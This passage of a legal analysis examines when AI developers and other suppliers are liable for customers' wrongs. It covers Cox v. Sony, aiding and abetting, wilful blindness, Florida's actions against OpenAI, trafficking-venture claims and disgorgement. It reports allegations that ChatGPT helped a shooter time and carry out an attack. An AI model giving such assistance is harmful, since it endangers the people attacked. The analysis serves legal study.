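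On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had discouraged piracy, and internet access has many lawful uses, so Cox wasn't liable even though it knew about the offending accounts and failed to cut them off.

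This was a larger change than the unanimous result suggests. Lower courts had long held defendants liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) says the majority appears to have rejected that standard.

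Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have kept a third route, the general law of aiding and abetting. She pointed out that *Grokster* had expressly left room for other fault-based rules. Under the majority's rule, she said, a provider risks no liability by selling a connection to a customer who explains that a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy.

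Sotomayor still sided with Cox, because Cox knew which connections people had used for piracy but not who had used them. The pirate might be a teenager, a lodger or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet companies with thousands of their own users, about whom Cox knew even less.

Her reading of *Grokster* is more convincing, since that opinion says plainly that *Sony* did not displace other theories of secondary liability. The majority's better argument is Thomas's point that the Copyright Act doesn't mention secondary liability, so any expansion should be left to Congress, which can still amend the Act.

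### Aiding and abetting in tort law

Outside copyright, victims of a supplier's customers who sue the supplier usually have to rely on aiding and abetting. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American injury law, a person is liable if he knows that another's conduct is a breach of duty and gives "substantial assistance or encouragement". In an influential 1983 case, a federal appeals court held a burglar's partner liable for a murder the burglar committed during a break-in. She had not planned or known about the killing, but for years she had kept accounts and typed letters for his trade in stolen goods.

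The social media companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) had a much weaker connection to the crime. After a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a terrorism statute that covers anyone who knowingly provides substantial assistance. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms, used algorithms that recommended its posts, and removed too few of its accounts.

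The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It described the core of aiding and abetting as conscious, culpable participation in a wrong to help it succeed. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and the relatives had not closely connected the companies' services to this attack. The justices also reasoned that a plaintiff with weak evidence of either knowledge or assistance needs stronger evidence of the other.

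#### Gun makers and rogue dealers

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is the closest commercial parallel to a developer that supplies its model through independent companies. The manufacturers sold guns to distributors, who sold them to dealers, and some dealers sold them illegally to buyers working for Mexican drug cartels. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. Mexico sued under an exception for companies that break gun laws themselves, arguing that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

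The Court had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, but it ruled unanimously against Mexico. As Sotomayor explains in her *Cox* opinion, Mexico accused the manufacturers of assisting an unspecified number of rogue dealers without identifying particular illegal sales they had helped with. An accusation that broad needs evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". The manufacturers had treated rogue dealers no differently from honest ones. They did not control the distributors, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew, or could find out, which dealers supplied the cartels.

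A gun manufacturer that knows only that some of its dealers are corrupt can avoid helping them only by investigating its dealers or by no longer selling guns. Failing to investigate may be careless, but it is poor evidence that the manufacturer wants the illegal sales. Once the manufacturer knows which dealer is corrupt, it can stop supplying that dealer, so a decision to continue supplying it reveals more about the manufacturer's attitude.

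A supplier's dealings with one customer can show intent even if nobody states it. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need, and had encouraged large orders with discounts. Three years earlier, the Court had upheld an appeals court's reversal of the convictions of people who merely sold supplies such as sugar and yeast to illegal distillers. The wholesaler's case was different because morphine was a restricted drug and the company had promoted sales in quantities that made the purpose hard to overlook.

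An AI developer may be worse placed than the gun makers on several of these points.

| Question | The gun makers | A developer selling through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it supply? | Distributors, who supply dealers | Often the app company directly |
| Can it find out which customers cause harm? | Mexico did not plausibly allege that it could | Often, by checking requests account by account |
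| Is it involved after the sale? | No | Yes, its servers produce every image |
| Does it treat abusers differently? | No | No, if all customers get standard terms |

The first three differences would help a plaintiff, but only the last concerns favouritism towards wrongdoers, and on that point a developer that supplies its customers on standard terms is in as strong a position as the gun makers were. Being able to identify an abusive app also doesn't mean that the developer has identified it. A plaintiff relying on these differences would do best to show that the developer's staff learned about a particular app and kept supplying it.

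### Choosing not to know

If knowledge can create liability, a supplier has a reason to avoid learning about harm. Courts therefore treat deliberate ignorance, also called wilful blindness, as equivalent to knowledge. In the leading modern case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a French competitor's deep fryer, using one bought in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without telling him that it had copied the design.

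Under the Supreme Court's test, a defendant is treated as knowing a fact if it believes there is a high probability that the fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. The fryer company met both conditions, so the Court treated it as knowing that it was encouraging patent infringement.

A federal appeals court had used the same idea in 2003 against Aimster, a file-sharing service that encrypted its users' exchanges so that it couldn't see what they were copying. Judge Richard Posner held that the encryption did not protect the service from a finding that it knew about the copying.

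A developer could meet the two conditions if its safety team reported that one app was probably a "nudify" service and a manager responded by switching off the logs for that account. It would be much harder to make that case against a developer that deletes all requests because hospitals and law firms insist on confidentiality. The doctrine also misses many companies that never looked for harm. A developer that never built a monitoring system, for example, hasn't necessarily taken a deliberate step to avoid learning a particular fact.

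Proving deliberate ignorance also helps a plaintiff no more than proving knowledge would. In a copyright case after *Cox*, evidence that a provider deliberately avoided learning about piracy will normally not be enough to establish liability, because evidence that it actually knew would not be enough either.

| Rule | State of mind the plaintiff must prove | Is knowledge of a particular wrongdoer enough? |
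|---|---|---|
| Contributory copyright infringement after *Cox* | Intent, shown by inducement or a tailored service | No |
| Inducing patent infringement | Knowledge that the acts infringe, or deliberate ignorance of it | Not without active encouragement |
| Aiding and abetting in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* | Conscious participation to help the wrong succeed | Sometimes, as evidence of intent |
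| Aiding and abetting in California tort law | Actual knowledge of the specific wrong | Yes, with substantial assistance |
| Negligence | None, if a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm | Not needed |

The California row matters to victims of sexual deepfakes because they will often sue under state law. *Cox* concerns copyright law, and *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* concern federal statutes, so state judges can set their own rules for ordinary injury claims, though they may find the reasoning in these cases persuasive.

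### Should knowing supply be enough?

The case for holding a knowing supplier liable, even if it doesn't want the harm, can be put in four steps:

1. It is wrong to give substantial help to someone who is seriously injuring others, unless there is a good reason to do so.
2. Supplying what the wrongdoer uses can be substantial help, whatever the supplier hopes will happen.
3. A supplier that knows which customer is responsible, and can cheaply refuse him, usually has no good reason to continue.
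4. A supplier that continues should therefore answer for the harm it helps to cause from then on.

Ordinary commerce is a problem for the second step. The operator of a "nudify" app also buys electricity, office space and food. If everyone who knew about the business had to stop dealing with it, a café owner could owe damages for selling the operator a sandwich. Common-law courts handle this by requiring that the help be "substantial". The model produces the images, while the sandwich contributes nothing specific to them. Rented servers are a harder case because they are closely involved but would serve any other business equally well.

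Critics of the third step worry about overblocking, meaning that a supplier will refuse lawful customers to protect itself. A notice is only an accusation, which may be mistaken or come from a competitor, or from a politician who dislikes a satirical picture. A supplier will tend to obey false notices as well as valid ones if it risks damages for ignoring a valid notice and loses almost nothing by obeying a false one. In *Cox*, a whole household, a hospital or a university residence could have lost internet access as the penalty for one person's piracy.

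AI developers can often be more precise, since they can refuse a single request and leave the account open. But automatic refusal also makes errors. Suppose the developer in the licensed app case installs a filter that catches 90% of the unlawful images and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones. Each month it stops 18,000 unlawful images and 19,800 lawful ones, so just over half of what it blocks is lawful. The developer loses only $990 a month in lawful sales, which gives it little reason to protect those users. A rule based on notice of specific abusers avoids most of these errors, because the developer has to examine only the accounts that someone has reported with evidence.

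Limiting liability to actual knowledge also answers much of the objection about surveillance. A supplier with a duty to discover wrongdoing would have to inspect everybody's requests, including medical questions and private photographs. Under this limit, it could wait for reports instead. But that leaves out some victims, because many people don't know that a fake image of them exists, let alone which developer to notify.

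A supplier that helped a customer do harm has a weak defence if it says that refusing would have been pointless because the customer would have gone to a competitor. Every competitor could say the same, and the victim would then have no claim against any of them. Customers do sometimes go elsewhere, though, and this reduces the good a refusal can do.

The argument succeeds for a supplier that has reliable notice of a particular abuser and a precise way to refuse him. It does not extend to a supplier with only general awareness of abuse, because the third step depends on knowing whom to refuse. The majority in *Cox* rejects even the narrower version in copyright. Its caution is easier to defend for an internet provider that has only household addresses than for a company that can examine the offending request.

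### Does Cox cover what a model generates?

The Congressional Research Service expects the *Cox* ruling to extend beyond internet providers. For example, it concludes that the ruling will make it harder for copyright owners to win against generative AI companies when some users make infringing content with their tools. If a user asks an image model for a well-known cartoon character and sells the result, the developer would not be a contributory infringer just for knowing in general that people do this. A general image model has obvious lawful uses, so the copyright owner would need evidence of inducement, such as an advertisement offering free copies of famous characters.

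But that analysis assumes that the user infringed and the developer only helped. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* notes that the decision does not itself change direct liability and may draw more attention to it. Cox carried files that other people had copied, but an image model produces a new file on the developer's own servers, so a copyright owner can argue that the developer itself made the copy. If a court agrees, the limits in *Cox* don't help the developer on that claim.

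*Cox* has little direct relevance to the girls in the Tennessee case. Their complaint is about sexual abuse, and although a yearbook photograph is usually copyrighted, the photographer normally owns the copyright. The decision could still influence their case if a judge adopted its view that knowing about a harm and failing to act does not prove intent.

### Florida's action against OpenAI

Florida is investigating whether an AI company can be criminally responsible for a shooting. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University, and prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there. On 21 April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI, as Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reported.

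The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office, filed in a later civil suit, repeats allegations from a case brought by one victim's widow. ChatGPT allegedly told Ikner when the student union was busiest, discussed how much national attention a school shooting would get, and explained how to operate his handgun minutes before the attack. OpenAI has denied ChatGPT was responsible and said it merely provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026).

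Florida's criminal investigation into OpenAI is based on the state's law of principals. Under that law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that another person commits or attempts may be as guilty as the perpetrator, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder".

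ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would have to prove a case against OpenAI or its staff. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, they would have to show that the defendant consciously intended the crime to happen and did something meant to assist it. A company's intent normally comes from the people who act for it, and it seems very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI wanted this shooting. Prosecutors might argue that the chatbot's answers reveal the company's intent, but they would be asking a court to treat software as an employee capable of intent.

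Knowledge might be easier to prove than intent. The office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten themselves or others, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, organisational charts and a list of ChatGPT employees. These records could show whether staff saw warnings about Ikner's account. If nobody did, prosecutors would face an unsettled question about whether a company knows what only its servers have processed. Each answer may have looked innocuous on its own, but a person who read the whole conversation might have been alarmed. Proof that an employee read it and did nothing would show particular knowledge, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

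The civil suit avoids that requirement. Uthmeier filed it on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County against several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, who is a defendant on nearly all the claims. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" killers, but none of its ten claims is for aiding and abetting. Four are for unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices under Florida's consumer protection statute. The others are for negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for defective design, strict liability for failing to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

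All ten concern the defendants' own conduct. Under the consumer statute, a violation is wilful if a company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, and each wilful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Florida can win these penalties without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended, or even knew about, the shooting, but it still has to prove that the company's practices were unlawful.

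A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In the latest reported step, the state asked on 28 September for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The criminal investigation was continuing when Uthmeier filed the civil suit. The widow's case is proceeding separately in federal court, where she argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

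Uthmeier has also asked for new legislation. WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that he wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, and Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* mentions heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring. He may doubt that existing law is enough, or he may want a clearer rule for future cases. The proposal's effect would depend largely on whether legislators kept the intent requirement. Without it, a company could face criminal penalties for an answer that no employee had seen.

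### The test cases

In the licensed app case, the developer has at most general awareness. It may know that about 1% of the app's images are unlawful, but not which users make them. Its terms forbid these images, and the other 99% are lawful. None of the contributory rules described here would make the developer liable on those facts.

Suppose a lawyer then sends the developer proof that one user of the app is making sexual images of the victim she represents, along with the account number the app attaches to his requests. The developer's staff confirm the report but do nothing, and the user makes 600 more images over the next month. Refusing his requests would have cost the developer $30. Under the California rule, a court could well hold the developer liable for those 600 images, though not for earlier ones or for other users' images. Sotomayor's approach might lead to the same result,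 because the developer knew which account was responsible and went on producing the images. If a court applied the *Cox* majority's rule to this kind of injury, the developer would not be liable.

The developer would be at greater risk of liability if it had trained, for a customer, a special version of its model that only undressed people in photographs without their consent. That version might have few or no lawful uses, even though the original model has many. A court that looked at the special version could find that the service was tailored to the wrong, which is enough even under *Cox*.

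Aiding and abetting depends on what the helper knew when it gave the help, and the developer of the downloaded model had never heard of the stranger when he downloaded it. A report about him a year later can't make the original release a knowing contribution to his acts. It could affect liability for later downloads if the developer still hosts the file and the same man asks for a new version. A developer that advertised the model for making sexual images of real people could still be liable for inducement, which doesn't require knowing the stranger's name.

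In the case of the supporter's video, the rival candidate may have the guiltiest state of mind and still not be liable. She may have heard about the fake confession a day early and hoped that voters would believe it. But she did not help by hoping, and she normally has no legal duty to stop the group. She would become an accomplice if she supplied the recordings of her opponent's voice, knowing what they were for.

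The toolmaker gave the essential help but probably knew nothing about it. Even if the group's request made the deception obvious, a plaintiff would have trouble proving that anyone at the company knew if only software processed the request.

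## Profiting from a harm

In the licensed app case, the developer receives 5 cents for each unlawful image, even if it doesn't know the image exists. Liability based on benefit starts from that payment and could apply to a developer that never dealt closely with its customers, didn't control them and intended no harm. But almost everyone who trades with a wrongdoer gains something, including his landlord and his phone company, so the scope of this liability depends heavily on which gains count and what else a victim has to prove.

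### Measuring the gain

The app pays the developer $100,000 a month, of which $1,000 comes from the unlawful images. That $1,000 is the developer's whole gain from the unlawful use if everyone would still have made the same lawful pictures without it.

The gain could also be much smaller or larger. If the app's operator paid a flat $100,000 a month for unlimited images, the developer would earn the same amount whether or not any were unlawful. On the other hand, some people may join because the app will undress anyone, and then use it mostly for lawful pictures. If the app became strict, they would leave, and the developer would also lose the income from their lawful pictures.

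| Assumption | Monthly revenue now | Monthly revenue without the unlawful images | Gain from the unlawful images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app pays per image, and other use stays the same | $100,000 | $99,000 | $1,000 |
| The app pays a flat fee | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| People drawn by the unlawful use make 30% of the lawful images | $100,000 | $69,300 | $30,700 |
| The app's bad name has cost it 100,000 lawful images a month | $100,000 | $104,000 | A loss of $4,000 |

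So the developer's share of the benefit could be 1% of its revenue from the app or nearly a third, and it couldn't tell which from its invoices alone. It could learn more by installing a filter and tracking its sales. The filter described earlier would directly reduce sales by $1,890 a month by blocking both lawful and unlawful images. A much larger fall would suggest that the unlawful use had been attracting customers, though some might have left because the filter kept blocking lawful images, such as their holiday photographs.

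A company can also gain growth, attention or political advantage without receiving money from the harmful use. The claims against Stability AI depend on a gain of this kind. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, the company said in 2022 that it had filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. Some users objected, and one called the filtering censorship. NPR also reported that researchers later found version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a more recent model produced a higher proportion of sexual content.

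This fits the plaintiffs' theory that Stability AI loosened its restrictions to win users back. But users also disliked version 2 because it was worse at imitating particular artists, so its unpopularity doesn't show how many of them wanted sexual images, let alone unlawful ones. The evidence about one Grok user is more direct. According to Annika Martin, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, police told Jane Doe 4 that her stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other models. If that is right, weak safeguards brought xAI at least one user.

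### From dance halls to internet providers

Copyright law has the most developed rule on profiting from a harm. A defendant is vicariously liable for someone else's infringement if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The defendant doesn't have to know about the infringement, and the infringer doesn't have to work for the defendant.

The Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024) traces the rule through a series of businesses, starting with landlords and dance halls. A landlord who charges a fixed rent and doesn't supervise his tenant is not liable if the tenant copies music at home. The owner of a dance hall who hires a band is liable for the songs it plays without permission, because he controls the premises and the music brings in customers. In a 1963 case, a department store was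 liable for bootleg records that another business sold on its premises, because the store could supervise the seller and took a percentage of every record sale, including sales of bootlegs.

In 1996 a federal appeals court extended the idea of profit to the operator of a swap meet, an outdoor market where vendors sold counterfeit recordings. The operator took no commission on the recordings but charged for admission, parking and food, and the court reasoned that cheap counterfeits were a "draw" for people who paid those charges. Napster, the file-sharing service, had a similar interest in its users' piracy, because more pirated music attracted more users and the company's future revenue depended on having more of them.

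America Online's subscribers could reach an online forum where people had posted infringing material. The company escaped liability because the copyright owner had no evidence that anyone had subscribed to America Online for that material, or left when it was no longer available.

The record companies that sued the internet provider Cox had the same difficulty. A jury found Cox vicariously liable, and the trial judge accepted that Cox had kept known infringers as customers to go on collecting their fees. In one message, an employee proposed giving a customer another chance although he would probably infringe again, and noted that "he pays 317.63 a month". The appeals court reversed the finding of vicarious liability because Cox charged a flat fee whatever its subscribers did online, and would have received the same money if they had all stopped infringing.

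The record companies also argued that piracy attracted customers. About 13% of Cox's traffic came from file-sharing between users, and more than 99% of that was infringing. Households with 20 or more notices of infringement paid more per month, on average, than households with one or two. The judges found this evidence insufficient because it did not show that subscribers chose Cox for its leniency. People need the internet for many reasons, and a large family might pay for a faster connection to watch films legally.

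Cox (2024) told the Supreme Court that the federal appeals courts agreed on this point for online service providers. According to Morrison Foerster, the justices then took up only the dispute over contributory liability, so they neither approved nor rejected the ruling on profit.

The developer in the licensed app case is in a weaker position than Cox. It charges per image, so it takes a payment from each unlawful sale, as the department store did. It can also refuse any request. If the app's users were infringing copyright, the developer could well be vicariously liable even if it didn't know about the infringement. But a girl whose photograph someone has altered can't normally use the rule, because her claim is not for copyright infringement.

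If legislators or judges extended the rule to her kind of injury, a developer could replace its charge per image with a monthly subscription and argue that it no longer profited directly from any particular picture. Under the swap-meet case, a flat fee can still be a direct benefit if people pay it because of the unlawful use. But the victim would have to prove that this was why people subscribed, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's records.

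### The cost of enforcing the rules

The Fourth Circuit considered what Cox would have earned if its customers had stopped infringing, while Cox's employee was thinking about what the company would lose by cutting a customer off. Cox may have earned nothing from the infringement itself, but by tolerating it, Cox kept a customer who paid $317.63 a month.

The same is true in the licensed app case, where the unlawful images bring the developer only $1,000 but closing the app's account would cost $100,000. A manager who looks only at revenue therefore has a much stronger reason to keep the account than the $1,000 alone would give. Precise enforcement reduces the conflict, since the filter loses about 2% of the sales that closing the account would.

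Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented recent example of such a conflict. Horwitz (2025) described internal company documents in the Reuters report *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In another document, it estimated that its users saw 15 billion of the more obvious scam advertisements every day.

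According to the documents, Meta banned suspicious advertisers only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. If the estimate was lower but still pointed to a scam, Meta charged the advertiser more, which it treated as a deterrent. In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted questionable advertisers to take measures that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million.

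Meta replied that the documents gave a selective and distorted view of its work. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but gave no corrected figure. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that it had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far in 2025.

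The $16 billion is a projection, and Meta may be right that it is too high, but the evidence about enforcement doesn't depend on that figure. Even if 0.15% was only a forecast, staff were weighing anti-fraud measures by how much revenue they would cost. A wrongful ban can ruin a small business, which is a legitimate reason to set a high threshold for bans, but it doesn't by itself explain why a company would measure its enforcement against its own revenue.

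This kind of evidence is most useful in a claim about the company's own conduct. A jury deciding whether weak safeguards were an honest mistake may reasonably want to know how many sales the company would have lost by strengthening them. The victim still has to show that the company should have acted, even if profit can explain why it didn't.

### Taking part in a trafficking venture

US trafficking law makes benefit part of the wrong. Under Section 1595 of the federal criminal code, a trafficking victim can sue anyone who "knowingly benefits" from taking part in a venture that they knew or should have known had engaged in trafficking. The defendant doesn't have to be a trafficker. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the victim has less to prove about the defendant's knowledge than in most aiding-and-abetting claims.

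A girl known as G.G. sued under this law. The defendant was Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. She had run away from home at 13, and in 2016 traffickers sold her for sex through advertisements on Backpage, a classifieds website that the government has since shut down. Salesforce had supplied Backpage since 2013, when law enforcement had already publicly called Backpage the country's most notorious trafficking site.

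In 2023 the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed her claim to proceed. Judge Hamilton (2023), in *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc*, set out four things she would have to prove:

- A venture had broken the criminal law on trafficking.
- Salesforce knew or should have known that it had.
- Salesforce took part in the venture.
- Salesforce knowingly benefited from taking part.

Backpage's ordinary business, including its growth, could count as the venture, and Salesforce could be liable without knowing about G.G. herself. Hamilton reasoned that otherwise a builder could knowingly construct a better brothel and avoid liability by not learning the names of the people inside.

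The benefit requirement did very little to narrow the claim. It was enough that Salesforce knew its contracts were earning money. G.G. didn't have to trace the money to trafficking, or show that Backpage had paid Salesforce as a reward for helping with it. The main limit was the requirement of participation, and Hamilton assumed that selling standard software, furniture or pizza to Backpage would not count as participating. Salesforce had allegedly gone further, repeatedly consulting Backpage about its needs and adapting its support to them.

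The Seventh Circuit (2023) refused to rehear the case, though four of its judges wanted to. One of them, Michael Scudder, agreed that G.G. had a valid claim but thought the opinion contained "overbroad and unnecessary language".

#### How much help is participation?

The January 2026 ruling in *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc* tested that line. After the case went back to the trial court, the plaintiffs dropped their allegations that Salesforce had designed software specially for Backpage, and accepted that Backpage had started with a standard product. Salesforce argued that this defeated the claim. Chief Judge Kendall (2026) disagreed, because Salesforce staff had allegedly spent years helping Backpage adapt the product, paid an outside firm to set up its marketing tools, and helped copy its system to the Netherlands when it wanted to move abroad. An account executive told Backpage he was "excited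 to hear about" its growth plans. Salesforce allegedly earned more than $1.4 million from the relationship, and didn't dispute at this stage that it had knowingly benefited.

Goldman (2026), a law professor, criticises the result in *Salesforce Still Can’t Avoid Tertiary Liability FOSTA Claims*. Goldman calls this "tertiary" liability because both Backpage and the trafficker who advertised on it stood between Salesforce and the victim. Many vendors help customers configure what they buy, and Goldman doubts that these vendors can judge whether a customer's business is legal. While Salesforce was supplying Backpage, courts repeatedly held that Backpage was not liable for other people's advertisements. The Seventh Circuit itself had stopped an Illinois sheriff from pressing Visa and Mastercard to cut the site off.

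Given that history, Salesforce's choice was less obviously wrong at the time than it looks now. The history is a weaker objection to the general rule, because a vendor whose staff spend years discussing one customer's growth is better placed to notice what that business does than a company that processes its card payments. Kendall also accepted that answering an occasional technical question would not be participation. The rule is harder to apply to the many vendors whose help falls somewhere between that and years of discussing growth.

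#### Why the cobalt buyers were not liable

The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in 2024 in a case about forced labour. Former child miners in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and relatives of miners who had died, sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla. They said the companies bought cobalt for batteries through suppliers that relied on forced child labour. One boy died at 17 when a tunnel collapsed. Another fell into a tunnel at 15 while carrying bags of rock, and was paralysed.

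The companies benefited from the cobalt, but Judge Rao (2024), in *John Doe 1 v. Apple Inc*, held that they had not taken part in a venture with the suppliers. They didn't own any part of those businesses or share their profits and risks, and an ordinary purchase is not a joint undertaking. The miners pointed out that Apple had arranged an audit of one supplier, and that some of the companies had backed industry programmes to improve mine conditions. Rao held that such efforts didn't give the companies control over their suppliers. This part of the ruling is sensible, because otherwise a buyer could reduce its risk by not asking about conditions in the mines.

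Rao distinguished the Salesforce case because Salesforce had a direct and continuous relationship with its customer and gave it tailored support. That distinction makes the two rulings compatible, but they also show that benefit did not decide either case. The electronics companies needed cobalt for their products, while Salesforce could have done without a customer worth $1.4 million over about five years.

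#### The claim against xAI and Stability AI

The Tennessee teenagers' trafficking claim relies on the same statute. The March complaint, Lieff Cabraser's *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), makes the claim against xAI under the heading "Beneficiary Liability", and the July amendment extends it to Stability AI.

The plaintiffs first have to show that trafficking occurred. The criminal provision they cite punishes those who recruit, advertise or otherwise deal in a person, knowing that someone will cause her to engage in a "commercial sex act". It fits G.G.'s case easily but is harder to apply to a girl whose yearbook photograph someone altered without her knowledge, since she didn't engage in any act. The alleged perpetrator's exchange of the files for sexual material of other children may supply the commercial element, but it doesn't obviously solve this problem.

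If the plaintiffs overcome that obstacle, they will need evidence of participation. An app that signed up for Grok through an automated page would resemble Backpage buying standard software. The claim would be much stronger if xAI's staff had helped the app's makers with their product. Stability AI may have no relationship with an app that uses its model, because it publishes the model for download. The model's popularity might count as a benefit, since the statute covers "anything of value", but it isn't evidence that Stability AI took part in the app's business.

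Kendall's ruling also bears on the Tennessee plaintiffs' separate claims under Masha's Law. Kendall held that G.G. couldn't use that law without alleging that Salesforce itself had committed one of the crimes the law lists, and benefiting under Section 1595 is not one of them. The Tennessee plaintiffs accuse xAI itself of such crimes, so they may avoid that problem, but they then have to prove that xAI committed them.

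### Giving up the gain

Courts usually measure damages by what the victim lost. Under disgorgement, a court instead orders the defendant to give up what it gained. The remedy often belongs to the law of unjust enrichment, which covers benefits that a person obtains at someone else's expense and has no right to keep. If a trustee secretly invests a client's money at a profit, the client can claim the profit even if the trustee has returned the money.

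In American law, a conscious wrongdoer generally has to give up the net profit from the wrong. In the licensed app case, suppose each image costs the developer 3 cents to generate. Its net profit from the unlawful images is then $400 a month, or 2 cents an image. If people attracted to the app by the unlawful use also make 30% of the lawful images, a court could arguably include the profit on those too, for a total of $12,280 a month.

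Damages of $500 an image would come to $10 million a month, far more than either sum. A victim who could claim only the developer's profit on one picture would get 2 cents, far less than it would cost her to make the claim.

Disgorgement is also a weak deterrent on its own. If victims discover and sue over one unlawful image in 20, the developer gives up $20 of its $400 and keeps $380. Even if they sue over every image, the developer only ends up where it would have been without the images. Legislatures can address this by adding a minimum award, as California did in its statute on the commercial use of a person's likeness, one of the laws in the Tennessee suit. A plaintiff can recover her losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use not counted in those losses. To establish the profits, she has to prove only the defendant's gross revenue from the use, and the defendant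 has to prove its costs. But she must also show that the defendant knowingly used her likeness, which may be difficult if only software handled the photograph.

The remedy works better when a company makes a large profit from many small wrongs. In *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm* (2024), the legal scholars Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Yotam Kaplan argue that social media companies should give up profits they earn from personalised recommendations that harm users. A person who has spent too many hours on upsetting videos may find it almost impossible to put a price on her loss, while the company keeps detailed records of what it earns from her attention.

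In *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (2025), Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan apply similar reasoning to AI developers. Developers train models on the work of writers, artists and others, usually without paying them, and then sell a product that may compete with them. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan argue that these creators should be able to claim part of the gain, even where copyright law gives them no clear remedy. A court would still have to decide how much of a model's value came from each person's work, and for most people that share would be close to nothing. Collective payments would be more practical than millions of separate claims.

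Both proposals concern gains from the company's own conduct, in recommending videos or training a model. Unjust enrichment is harder to claim when an independent customer commits the wrong. The app company paid the developer for a service and received it, so the developer can say it earned the money. The victim would have to show that the developer gained at her expense, perhaps by selling the use of her likeness. The cobalt miners also claimed unjust enrichment, but their appeal on that claim relied entirely on the supposed venture and failed with it.

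### Whether beneficiaries owe something to victims

Philosophers have considered whether benefiting from a wrong can create a duty for someone who neither took part in it nor was at fault. Suppose a man steals a bicycle and gives it to his niece. She has done nothing wrong, but once she learns it was stolen, she should return it to its owner. Nearly everyone accepts this, so innocent people aren't always entitled to keep what they gain from a wrong.

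*On Benefiting from Injustice* (Daniel Butt, 2007) uses cases in which one person gains from a wrong done to another to argue for a general duty to compensate the victim. Someone who sincerely condemns a wrong should want its effects undone. If she keeps her gain while the victim goes uncompensated, she is treating the wrong as acceptable when it happens to suit her. The duty therefore matters most when the wrongdoer can't or won't pay. It is limited to the gain, so an innocent beneficiary ends up no worse off than if the wrong had never happened.

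The principle is harder to defend when the beneficiary did not take the gain from the victim. Suppose vandals wreck a bakery's oven, and for a week its customers go to the café across the road. The café owner has gained from a crime, but it seems odd to say that she owes the baker the week's profits, since she earned them by making breakfast. Christian Barry and David Wiens argue in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016) that innocent beneficiaries owe victims a special duty only if receiving or keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. The niece meets this condition because the owner's loss continues for as long as she keeps the bicycle, but the café owner does not, because her profits don't prolong the damage to the bakery.

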